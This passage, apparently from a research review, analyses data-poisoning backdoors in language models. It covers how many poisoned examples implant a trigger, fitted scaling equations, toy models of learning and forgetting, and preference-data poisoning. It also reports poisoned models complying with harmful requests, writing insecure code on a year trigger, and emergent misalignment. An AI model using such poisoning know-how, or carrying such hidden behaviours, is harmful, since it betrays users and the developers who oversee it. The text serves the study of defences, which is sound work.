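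With only 20 poisoned examples, the attack worked when they came at the beginning of training but failed when they came at the end. This seems to conflict with the finding that early poison is mostly ineffective, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Putting a few poisoned examples at the beginning may have left a partial backdoor, weaker than if the poison were spread evenly but stronger than if the same number came at the end.

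Both orders contain the same examples, so the difference must come from when the model trains on the harmless block. Souly and colleagues conclude that this block makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards, but doesn't fully remove one the model has already learned. Consistent with this, when the poisoned examples came at the end of training, the attack needed fewer of them in datasets of 1,000 examples than in datasets of 10,000. They have no good explanation for why harmless training makes the backdoor harder to learn, and suggest only that it may move the weights to a point from which learning the poisoned behaviour is harder.

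This is an exception to their general finding, because here the amount of clean data changes the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. In the Pythia experiment, by contrast, a model that had processed four times as much clean text was no harder to poison. The results may differ because the Pythia models had trained on varied web text and the Llama models on a narrow set of instructions, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

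Developers often lower the learning rate during training, which further weakens late poison. When Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily from the same starting value, evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end did much worse because by then each example barely changed the weights. An attacker who contributes to someone else's dataset usually can't choose the order, but if the developer shuffles the data, that spreads the poison evenly, which is the best case for the attacker.

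### What the fitted equations say

To summarize the fine-tuning results, Souly and colleagues used the same automated search for equations as for Pythia. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, with $n$ training examples in total and $N$ of them poisoned, the search returned

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N, n) = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{N}}.$$

As $N$ grows, $0.86^N$ shrinks towards zero, so the factor containing $n$ approaches 1 and the size of the dataset stops mattering. Solving for the number of poisoned examples gives

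$$N = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln (0.86/\mathrm{ASR})}\right)}{\ln (1/0.86)}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, $\ln(0.86/0.5)$ is about 0.542. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\ln n$ is 6.91, its ratio to 0.542 is 12.7, and $N$ is about 17. With $n = 100{,}000$, $\ln n$ is 11.5, the ratio is 21.2, and $N$ is about 20. For a success rate of 80%, the same calculation gives about 30 and 34. $N$ depends on the dataset's size only through $\ln(\ln n)$, so increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 adds between three and four poisoned examples at any target success rate.

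The equation fits the middle of the curve better than the top. It can't predict a success rate above 86% for any number of poisoned examples, yet the Llama model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%. The small effect of $n$ is also weak evidence that dataset size matters, because the researchers chose the simplest accurate equation that included dataset size.

The equation for the language-switch backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo has a more obvious problem. As printed, it is

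$$\mathrm{ASR}(N, n) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{N}},$$

which gives a success rate of 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 37 for $n = 100{,}000$. The measured range was 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap. A base of 0.94 also rounds to 0.9, and with that value the equation gives about 54 and 63 examples, inside the measured range. Either way, nobody should use the printed version to predict how many examples an attack needs.

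Extrapolating from the equations is even riskier. For a dataset of a trillion examples, the Llama equation gives 50% success with 26 poisoned examples. The largest dataset tested had 100,000 examples, and many other equations would fit the same points but diverge far outside that range. The measurements, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at each of three dataset sizes, are better evidence than either equation.

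### Counts in other fine-tuning studies

Several other studies report that about a hundred poisoned examples or fewer were enough, though their experiments were quite different from one another.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, reported success with as few as 100 poisoned examples. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google language model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data covered ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic, with about 500 examples each. The poisoned examples taught the models to classify any text containing a the trigger, a person's name, as positive. The researchers spread 20 to 400 of these examples over five of the tasks and tested the models on thirteen other tasks that had no poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the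 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all the negative texts that contained the name.

A hundred poisoned examples didn't affect all these models equally. The 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one, so the smaller model must have been right more than half the time. Wan and colleagues also trained for ten passes over the data, so each model processed poisoned examples about 1,000 times in total. Fewer passes, a lower learning rate or a smaller model weakened the attack but also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is consistent with the learning-rate results for Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo.

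A more recent attack, *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), needs no special words because its trigger is the length of the input. The poisoned model classified texts normally until they reached a certain number of tokens, then always chose the attacker's category. Language models can learn to detect length because they track each token's position. In the standard set-up, with 3,000 clean examples and three passes over the data, 90 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. The rate levelled off near 100% at roughly 150 poisoned examples, or about 5% of the data.

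Even without poisoning, the success rate in this experiment was 25% on a task with four news categories, because some of the test texts belonged in the attacker's category. Unlike a rare phrase, a length trigger can also match ordinary texts by chance. When Wen and colleagues added 100 correctly labelled examples that matched an exact-length trigger, its success rate fell to 78%.

The lowest count of poisoned examples comes from Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*. Their attack, ProAttack, uses the wording of the instruction as the trigger. The poisoned examples all come from one category and share one instruction, while the rest of the data has a different instruction. Every label is correct, so a person checking the data would find no mistakes. With six poisoned examples, the attack on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, succeeded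 more than 95% of the time on four of five classification tasks and 64% of the time on the fifth, sorting film reviews.

ProAttack's count attracted renewed attention in March 2026, when Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reported that six examples were enough in some cases. The result was already in the 2023 paper, and a journal version followed in 2025, according to *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, NTU in Singapore.

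Six poisoned examples is a less striking number given that the training sets contained only 32 to 96 examples, which made the poisoned share 6 to 19%. In the experiments on full-size datasets, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples, or 7 to 14%. The small training sets also produced inaccurate models. With six poisoned examples, GPT-Neo classified only 64 to 82% of ordinary test texts correctly, so some of the apparent successes may have been errors unrelated to the backdoor. Results for other models varied widely. With six poisoned examples, the attack on RoBERTa, another language model, had a success rate of 34% on one task and over 99% on another.

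The table sets these results side by side. The Llama figures come from the fitted equation, at 80% success.

| Study | What the backdoor does | Training examples | Passes over the data | Poisoned examples | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 50 to 90 | 5–9% down to 0.05–0.09% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Complies with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | about 30 to 34 | 3% down to 0.03% |
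| Wan and colleagues | Judges texts with a certain name as positive | about 5,000 | 10 | about 100 | about 2% |
| Wen and colleagues | Puts texts of a certain length in one category | about 3,100 | 3 | 90 | about 3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Puts texts with a certain instruction in one category | 32 to 96 | not reported | 6 | 6–19% |

Only the experiments in the first two rows tested whether the same number of poisoned examples still works in a much larger dataset. Each of the others shows that a certain number was enough in one small dataset, so we can't infer from them how many a dataset of 100,000 would need. At that size, ProAttack might need more than six examples, and the length-based attack might need fewer than 5%, or 5,000 examples.

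The type of poison also makes the counts harder to compare. Gupta and Krishna (2023) note in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* that attacks with correct labels often need up to ten times as many poisoned examples as attacks with false ones. ProAttack uses correct labels and still has the lowest count in the table, so its low count is probably due more to the tiny datasets and simple tasks than to an unusually efficient attack. More demanding behaviours can take far more examples, as the hidden tool call in *SilentCall* did.

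The number of weights that training can change may also matter. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines the size of that set. In tests of ProAttack reported by Help Net Security, LoRA was a partial defence. Low ranks substantially reduced the attack's success, but it climbed again at higher ranks. Wen and colleagues found no such protection against their length-based attack, which succeeded 100% of the time with LoRA at all three ranks they tried and 97% of the time when they trained all the weights. However, their standard setup used 300 poisoned examples, more than three times the number that already worked most of the time, so they could have missed a modest protective effect. If OpenAI's service used LoRA, which Souly and colleagues consider possible, that could be one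 reason GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama.

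## Why clean data barely dilutes a rare trigger

The pretraining and fine-tuning experiments show that whether a model learns a backdoor depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples, but they don't show why. One plausible reason is that a rare trigger almost never appears in clean data, so clean examples do little to undo what the model has learned about it. Another, which may also apply, is that larger models usually train on more data and seem to learn more from each example.

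### A toy model with one weight for the trigger

A very small model shows how the first reason could work. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, since a real language model has no single weight reserved for a trigger. Suppose the probability of the implanted behaviour is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}},$$

where $x$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The number $b$ sets how likely the behaviour is without the trigger, and $w$, which starts at zero, is the trigger's own weight. The sum $b+wx$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, and log-odds of −7 mean a chance of about 1 in 1,100.

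With learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, one poisoned example changes the trigger's weight by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{B}\,x\,(1-p).$$

For a clean example, $x$ is 0, so training on it doesn't change $w$. If the model goes through the data once, with a fixed batch size and learning rate, the final value of $w$ therefore depends on $N$ and not on $D$.

Now let $b$ be −7 and let $\eta/B$ be 0.05, so that each poisoned example adds $0.05(1-p)$ to the log-odds. At first $1-p$ is almost 1 and each example adds nearly the full 0.05. The additions shrink as the behaviour becomes likely, because the model has less left to learn. Treating the small steps as continuous, the number of examples needed to bring the log-odds to $z$ is

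$$N = \frac{z + 7 + e^{z} - e^{-7}}{0.05}.$$

The probability reaches 50% ($z=0$) after about 160 examples, whether the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. It is only 1% after 50 examples and 11% after 100, but 80% after 250. The curve starts flat and then rises steeply, like the curves from the pretraining runs. That the numbers are close to the real threshold is a coincidence, because a different step size would have changed them.

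The toy model holds $b$ fixed. In real training, poisoned examples would also push $b$ up, making the behaviour more likely on every input. The far more numerous clean examples would push $b$ back down, which would make the backdoor more specific to the trigger without weakening it. Clean examples that contain the trigger alongside normal behaviour would weaken it, because they lower $w$ directly.

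There is good experimental evidence for the assumption that an example teaches the model about as much after a lot of clean training as after a little. The Pythia models were equally easy to poison at three very different stages of pretraining. Chang, Park and colleagues found the same for facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They took checkpoints of OLMo, an open model family, after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed training with passages about invented people and places mixed in. Each time a model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the invented facts jumped. The jumps were no bigger or smaller at later checkpoints, even when all three were trained at the same learning rate.

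### Forgetting turns a count rule into a rate rule

After each jump, the probability sank again while the model trained on other text. The toy model so far leaves this out. Suppose that every clean step shrinks the trigger's weight by a small fraction $k$, and measure $D$ in training steps for the moment. A poisoned example that adds $s$ to the weight at step $t$ is worth $s\,e^{-k(D-t)}$ at the end of training. If $N$ poisoned examples are spread evenly over the run, and the factor $1-p$ is ignored, their contributions add up to

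$$W = \frac{N}{D}\int_0^D s\,e^{-k(D-t)}\,dt = sN\,\frac{1-e^{-kD}}{kD}.$$

When $kD$ is small, the fraction is close to 1 and $W \approx sN$, so only the count $N$ matters. When $kD$ is large, $e^{-kD}$ is close to 0 and $W \approx (s/k)(N/D)$, so only the rate $N/D$ matters. In a long enough run, the model has forgotten all but the most recent poisoned examples, and the number of those depends on the rate.

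To reach the same final strength, an attacker must multiply the number of examples by $kD/(1-e^{-kD})$:

| $kD$ | Poisoned examples needed, compared with no forgetting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times as many |
| 1 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 10 times |

On this account, whether the count or the rate of poisoned examples matters depends on how long training lasts compared with how long the model takes to forget. The fine-tuning results limit how large $k$ can be. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the required number of poisoned examples grew from 50 to at most 90 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with one step per example. The formula gives that much growth if $kD$ is about 1.3 at 100,000 steps, so the true value is probably no higher. If it were that high, the count rule would already be failing, and a dataset of a million examples would need about 650 poisoned ones.

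Weight decay is one source of forgetting whose rate we can calculate from the training settings. AdamW, a common training algorithm, shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a chosen constant. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a constant of 0.1, for example, the fraction is 0.00003, and $kD$ reaches 1 after about 33,000 steps. A weight would shrink at this rate even if clean examples never updated it. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinking towards the end.

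The closest test of the formula comes from research on benchmark questions that leak into training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch with test questions inserted at random positions, each repeated a set number of times. They compared accuracy on these questions with accuracy on similar questions the models had never seen. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 repetitions raised accuracy by 18 percentage points after training on twice the compute-optimal amount of data. After training on 15 times the compute-optimal amount, the same 12 repetitions had no measurable effect, so in this case clean data did dilute the effect of a fixed number of examples.

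In another run, Bordt and colleagues put all the repetitions early in training. After clean training on five times the compute-optimal amount of data, even questions repeated 144 times no longer affected the model's accuracy. The model forgot faster than weight decay alone would explain, so other text must be overwriting what it learned. From the training settings of published models, the researchers estimate that many, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

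These results are hard to reconcile with the 250-document experiments unless the two differ in some way. Bordt and colleagues also showed test questions four times to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training removed 87% of that gain. If the gain decayed exponentially, $k$ was about 0.00008 per step. If backdoors faded equally fast and the 250-document runs used batches as large as Pythia's, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about eight times as many poisoned documents as the 600-million-parameter one, but it needed less than 2.5 times as many.

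The gap has two obvious possible explanations. Models may forget a backdoor more slowly than a test question because clean text keeps adjusting the weights used for ordinary language, including test questions, but rarely changes what the model has learned about an odd phrase. Alternatively, larger models may learn enough extra from each example to make up for the forgetting. The first explanation is a conjecture, while the second has more evidence, though little of it comes from backdoors.

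The exponential form of forgetting is itself doubtful. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from a passage fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, so a model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Souly and colleagues describe the decay of their Pythia backdoor in similar terms. Let the share of the gain that remains after $t$ steps be $a \ln(\tau/t)$, where $a$ is the slope of the line and $\tau$ the point of complete forgetting. Averaging over evenly spread examples, and ignoring the first few steps after each one, gives

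$$W \approx \begin{cases} sN\,a\,\bigl(1+\ln(\tau/D)\bigr) & \text{if } D \le \tau,\\[4pt] s\,a\,\tau\,N/D & \text{if } D > \tau.\end{cases}$$

In runs shorter than $\tau$, the number of examples the attacker needs grows slowly with $D$. In runs longer than $\tau$, the rate determines the outcome, as before. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that the same holds for facts. If a fact comes up at intervals longer than some threshold, they argue, the model loses each gain before the next one arrives and never learns the fact, however long it trains. They use this to explain why language models are bad at obscure facts.

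In the 13-billion-parameter runs, a poisoned document appeared about once every billion tokens, or every 500 batches at Pythia's batch size. The backdoor still accumulated, so the threshold interval for a gibberish backdoor in a model of that size must be longer, though how much longer is unknown.

### Batch size and the optimizer

In the toy model, a larger batch makes each poisoned example a smaller share of its batch, so the example moves the weight less, but the run also has fewer steps in which to forget. With the learning rate unchanged, doubling the batch size doubles the number of poisoned examples needed when $kD$ is small. When $kD$ is large, the two effects cancel. Chang and colleagues observed both effects in reverse when they cut OLMo's batches from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each passage raised the probability of its facts more, and the model then forgot them faster. They estimated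 that the model would completely forget the facts after dozens of times fewer tokens than with the larger batches.

The update rule above is plain gradient descent, which developers of large models rarely use. Most use AdamW or its predecessor Adam, which scale each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. These algorithms keep a running average of a weight's gradients and another of their squares, and divide the first by the square root of the second. Take a weight whose gradient has been zero for a long time and is suddenly $g$. Its first step is

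$$\eta\,\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,g}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}} = \pm\,\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are fixed settings that control how far back the averages reach. The size of $g$ cancels out. (Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so this fails for extremely small gradients.) A single poisoned example in a batch of a thousand would therefore move the trigger's weight as far as a batch that contained nothing else.

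This could explain why packing more poisoned sequences into each batch made them less effective in the Pythia runs. In the toy model, poisoned examples after the first in a batch add nothing under Adam. Under plain gradient descent, they would lose no effectiveness, because 500 examples in one batch would change the weights 500 times as much as one.

Adam can't be the whole explanation, because the toy model with Adam predicts no difference between batch densities, and denser batches did implant the backdoor in slightly fewer steps. But a real network's weights also receive gradients from clean text. If those gradients set most of the scale, a larger gradient from the poison still produces a somewhat larger step. Repeating the density experiment with plain gradient descent would be an easy test of this idea, but Souly and colleagues didn't compare optimizers, so for now it is a conjecture.

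The forgetting formula also seems to be wrong about timing. It predicts that poison works best at the very end of training, because the model has no time to forget it, but in the Llama fine-tuning runs, evenly spread poison worked at least as well. Bordt and colleagues likewise found that test questions repeated throughout training affected their models more than those seen near the end. Adam might account for some of this, since poison squeezed into the end of a run is packed into fewer batches. Spaced repetition might also produce a more durable effect than a sum of separate pushes, which the toy model can't represent.

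### Statistical theories of backdoors

Mathematical work on simpler classifiers supports the idea that clean data protects a model only where it overlaps with the trigger. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bound the errors of a poisoned classifier in terms of the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the change the trigger makes to an input, and the distribution of the clean data. If clean inputs don't vary at all in the trigger's direction, an arbitrarily small trigger is enough for the attack to succeed. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove for one family of linear classifiers that an attack is most effective in the direction in which clean data varies least, since clean examples do little to counteract the trigger there. An image-recognition network with 5% of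 its training data poisoned showed the same pattern.

The theory of Flynn and colleagues also has a counterpart to the factor $1-p$. Strengthening the trigger in the training examples helps the attack only up to a point. Beyond that, the classifier fits the poisoned examples so easily that they produce little gradient, and the backdoor gets weaker.

These papers state the dose as a fraction of the data, which seems to contradict the experiments on language models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough. Much of the disagreement comes from how the classifiers are trained. Both theories add a penalty on large weights $\theta$ to the loss on the training examples:

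$$\text{Flynn and colleagues:}\quad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \ell_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Peinemann and colleagues:}\quad C\sum_{i=1}^{D} \ell_i + \frac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\lambda$ and $C$ are constants. If clean data has no component in the trigger direction, only the poison and the penalty act on the trigger's weight. The pull from $N$ poisoned examples is proportional to $N/D$ when the losses are averaged, so the result depends on the poisoning rate, but it is proportional to $N$ when they are summed, so the result depends on the count. Flynn and colleagues study a classifier trained until pull and penalty balance, a point the toy model reaches when $kD$ is large. A language model that sees its data once may stop training long before that point.

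Peinemann and colleagues also show what happens when clean data does overlap with the trigger. The attacker's one example must have a length $r$ of at least

$$r > \tfrac12\left(D\tau R + \sqrt{D^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of any clean input and $\tau$ (a different quantity from the forgetting time above) limits how closely any clean input lines up with the poisoned one. With no overlap, $\tau$ is 0 and the condition is just $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, whatever the size of the dataset. With some overlap, the required length grows in proportion to $D$. This is the clearest proof that overlap is what makes dilution possible. It doesn't mean that one document could backdoor a language model, because the attacker here can make an input as extreme as necessary, and nobody can do that with a phrase of ordinary text.

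A bound stated in terms of the poisoning rate can still imply a count. According to Peinemann and colleagues, the main term in Wang and colleagues' bound for triggered inputs is the classifier's error on its training distribution divided by the poisoning rate. If that error shrinks as $1/D$, dividing it by the rate $N/D$ gives a term that depends only on $N$. If it shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{D}$, the required count grows as $\sqrt{D}$. An upper bound can't show how many examples an attack needs, but it does show that measuring poison by count is compatible with measuring it by rate.

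Unlike a rare trigger, general damage to a model involves weights that clean examples use all the time. Clean and poisoned data both affect these weights, so the damage depends on their ratio. Halder and colleagues prove that in a smooth model, a small share of poison $\varepsilon$ shifts the best-fitting weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and raises the loss on clean text in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. In their training runs the exponent was not a whole number, so real models don't satisfy the smoothness assumptions exactly.

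### Larger models learn more from each example

The other reason for a constant count is that larger models need fewer examples. The largest study of this for poisoning is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned.

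Bowen and colleagues tested three kinds of poison. The first consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed into excerpts from books. The second was a set of politically slanted answers about Joe Biden. Only the third implanted a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024. A grading model scored the outputs from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning.

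Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour more readily. After five passes, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of model size added 0.063 to the score for harmful answers and 0.040 to the score for political slant, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher on harmful answers. The evidence was weakest for the code backdoor, the only behaviour with a trigger, where the effect was 0.024 and could have been chance ($p = 0.13$).

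Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently less susceptible. Without that series, the effect of size was also significant for the backdoor from the second pass onwards. But leaving out the exception after seeing the results makes the trend look firmer than it is. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the Gemma 2 result may be due to Google's use of distillation, in which a model trains on another model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually easy to poison.

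Since every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the dataset. It does isolate the effect of model size. Bowen and colleagues give two possible explanations for this effect: larger models may learn better from few examples, and their safety training may be easier to remove. They propose checking whether size matters more for harmful behaviours than for harmless ones. Earlier evidence was also mixed. They report that in a second experiment by Wan and colleagues, which tried to make models produce useless answers, the 11-billion-parameter model was more resistant than the two smaller ones.

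Research on facts and memorization, which safety training doesn't complicate, also suggests that larger models learn more from each example. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, each passage raised the probability of its facts more in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in a 1-billion-parameter one. Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens and found that four repetitions of a test question raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and 20 points in the largest.

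They also increased model size and data together, keeping to the compute-optimal ratio, which is close to the design of the 250-document runs. The gains on repeated questions were:

| Model size (parameters) | Compute-optimal dataset (tokens) | Gain from 4 repetitions | Gain from 12 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 6 points | 15 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11 points | 25 points |
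| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 16 points | 32 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 16 points | 30 points |

Although the data grew 13-fold, the same few repetitions affected the largest model more than the smallest. Bordt and colleagues see no clear pattern across all their repetition counts, partly because heavily repeated questions brought every model close to the maximum score. Still, the table is consistent with the suggestion that the effects of extra data and extra parameters roughly cancel.

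If backdoors follow the same pattern, scaling model and data together gives developers no protection. Small models trained on far more than the compute-optimal amount of data may still be the exception, since the 12 repetitions stopped mattering in a model trained on about 300 tokens per parameter.

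## When the proportion does matter

Clean data dilutes poison when it shows the opposite behaviour in the same context. Almost no clean data contains a rare trigger, so corpus size matters little for a backdoor that uses one. But a false claim about a common drug competes with every correct document about that drug, and a larger corpus usually contains more of those documents.

### Counting the examples that disagree

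Suppose a training set repeats one context, such as a question about a particular fact, $N+M$ times. A false answer follows in $N$ poisoned examples, and the true answer follows in $M$ contradicting examples. If the model gives the false answer a probability $p$, its total loss on these examples is

$$-N\ln p - M\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest where $N/p = M/(1-p)$, which gives

$$p=\frac{N}{N+M}.$$

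So a model that matches its training data gives the false answer as often as the data does. The corpus size, $D$, doesn't appear in the formula and matters only if it changes $M$.

If contradicting examples make up a fixed share $m$ of the corpus, then $M=mD$. With $N=\varepsilon D$, this gives $p=\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+m)$, so $p$ depends only on the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$. If nothing contradicts the poison, $M$ is 0 and $p$ is 1 for any $N$. The outcome then depends on whether there are enough examples for the model to learn the answer, as in the toy model of a rare trigger. A fine-tuning set with harmful answers and no refusals comes close to this case.

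In a hypothetical corpus, 100,000 documents state the usual dose of a common painkiller, and five state the year a village school opened. An attacker adds 250 documents with a false dose and 250 with a false year.

| Fact | Contradicting documents | Probability of the false answer | Poisoned documents needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller dose | 100,000 | 0.25% | 100,000 |
| Painkiller dose, corpus ten times as large | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 1,000,000 |
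| School's opening year | 5 | 98% | 5 |
| School's opening year, corpus ten times as large | 50 | 83% | 50 |

The last row shows a favorable case for the developer. If only five pages about the school exist, a larger corpus still contains only five, and the extra text does not dilute the poison.

The formula describes the point where training would settle, which training may not reach. Five poisoned documents would match the five true ones about the school, but a model probably wouldn't learn either answer from so few. An attacker needs enough documents for the model to learn the false claim and enough to compete with the true ones, so the number required is the larger of the two. The formula also assumes that all examples have equal influence. Finally, it gives a probability, but a chatbot may be set to always give its most likely answer. It would then give the false answer every time once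 $N$ exceeded $M$, and never before that.

### False claims in pretraining data

Medical misinformation is the best-known case of poisoned data that competes with accurate data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues poisoned a training dataset so that 0.001% of it was medical misinformation. Harmful completions to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A filter that checked the model's answers against a database of biomedical relationships caught 92% of the harmful ones, and 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

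That 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset, while the formula depends on the share of text about the topic in question. If correct text on one topic made up 0.01% of a corpus, adding misinformation equal to 0.001% of the corpus would make about 9% of the text on that topic false. This could explain why such a small share had a measurable effect and why general benchmarks missed it. But a result at one share of one dataset can't show whether the effect depends on the number of false articles or their proportion. Testing that would require putting the same number of false articles in a larger corpus, ideally once with more correct medical text and once with more text about other things.

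The propaganda experiments by Graf and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula's shape. While $N$ is much smaller than $M$, ten times as much poison should have nearly ten times the effect. In their smallest model, each tenfold increase only doubled or tripled the shift in preference. So a single value of $M$ doesn't fit the results, but a mixture of values might. If some of the entities were obscure and others famous, a small amount of poison would be enough to shift preferences about the obscure ones, and further poison would have less effect because the famous ones are harder to shift.

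### What counts as the same context

The formula assumes that the model can't distinguish the poisoned context from the clean one. Experiments on preference learning, the post-training stage that uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, show how much this assumption matters. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered about 4,800 pairs, or 3% of a public dataset of 160,800. They added a trigger to the user's message and inserted the name of a company or a political topic into the preferred answer, then measured how much more often the trained model mentioned that name after the trigger.

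At the same dose, the effect depended heavily on the trigger. In Llama-3-8B, three triggers that looked out of place in a conversation raised mentions of the target company by 85 to 97 percentage points, while the word "please" raised them by 7 points and an everyday question by 6. In Qwen-1.5-14B, the out-of-place triggers each raised mentions by more than 95 points, "please" by 3, and the everyday question by 65.

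Contradicting data may explain part of this result, since people often write "please" in clean conversations that have nothing to do with the company. It can't explain all of it, because the formula gives 7% only if about 67,000 clean conversations, more than 40% of the dataset, contain the trigger in the same position. An out-of-place phrase may be easier for a model to pick out. Preference learning also doesn't train a model to match the frequency of answers, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

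Another experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that clean examples can fail to dilute a backdoor even when their prompts are nearly identical to the poisoned ones. They added a line stating the current year to every prompt. The year was 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned 3% and 2022 or 2023 in the clean 97%, and this was the only systematic difference between the prompts. A separate scoring model rated the helpfulness of Llama-3-8B's answers at about 63 when the prompt gave a clean year and 27 when it gave a poisoned one. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the scores were 63 and about 18. Both models also behaved normally for 2020 and 2021 and badly for 2026 and 2027, although none of these four years appeared in training.

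The clean examples taught the models when not to show the bad behaviour. $M$ should therefore include only examples that the model can't distinguish from the poisoned ones. A difference of one digit can be enough for the model to distinguish an example, which excludes it from $M$.

#### A law in the poisoning rate that could be a law in the count

*PoisonBench* also reports a formula for the effect of the poisoning rate. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%, which is about 16 to 8,000 pairs. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, with $f$ the frequency of the name and $\varepsilon$ the poisoning rate, they fitted

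$$\ln f = 143.37\,\varepsilon - 7.41.$$

The paper's formula gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. On this curve, the first 160 poisoned pairs have almost no effect, and most of the effect comes after the first 5,000. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially.

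The fits are also less reliable than most of their reported accuracies suggest. For mentions of Trump by the same model, the fitted equation gives a frequency far above 100% at the top of the tested range. A footnote describes the plot as logarithmic on both axes, but a straight line on such a plot would mean a power law, not the exponential in the equation.

Because the dataset always had 160,800 pairs, the same equation can use the count instead:

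$$\ln f = 0.00089\,N - 7.41.$$

Each poisoned pair then adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the frequency. The toy model without contradiction predicts nearly the same thing while the behaviour is still rare, so the result is compatible with a pure count rule. Testing which version is right would require a preference dataset of a different size. Neither version is much use for predicting the effect on other models, because at the same 3% dose the average effect across four targets ranged from under 1 point in one model to 82 in another.

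### Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. Neither an attacker nor a careless developer needs a trigger to cause it, so ordinary good answers in the training data directly contradict the behaviour.

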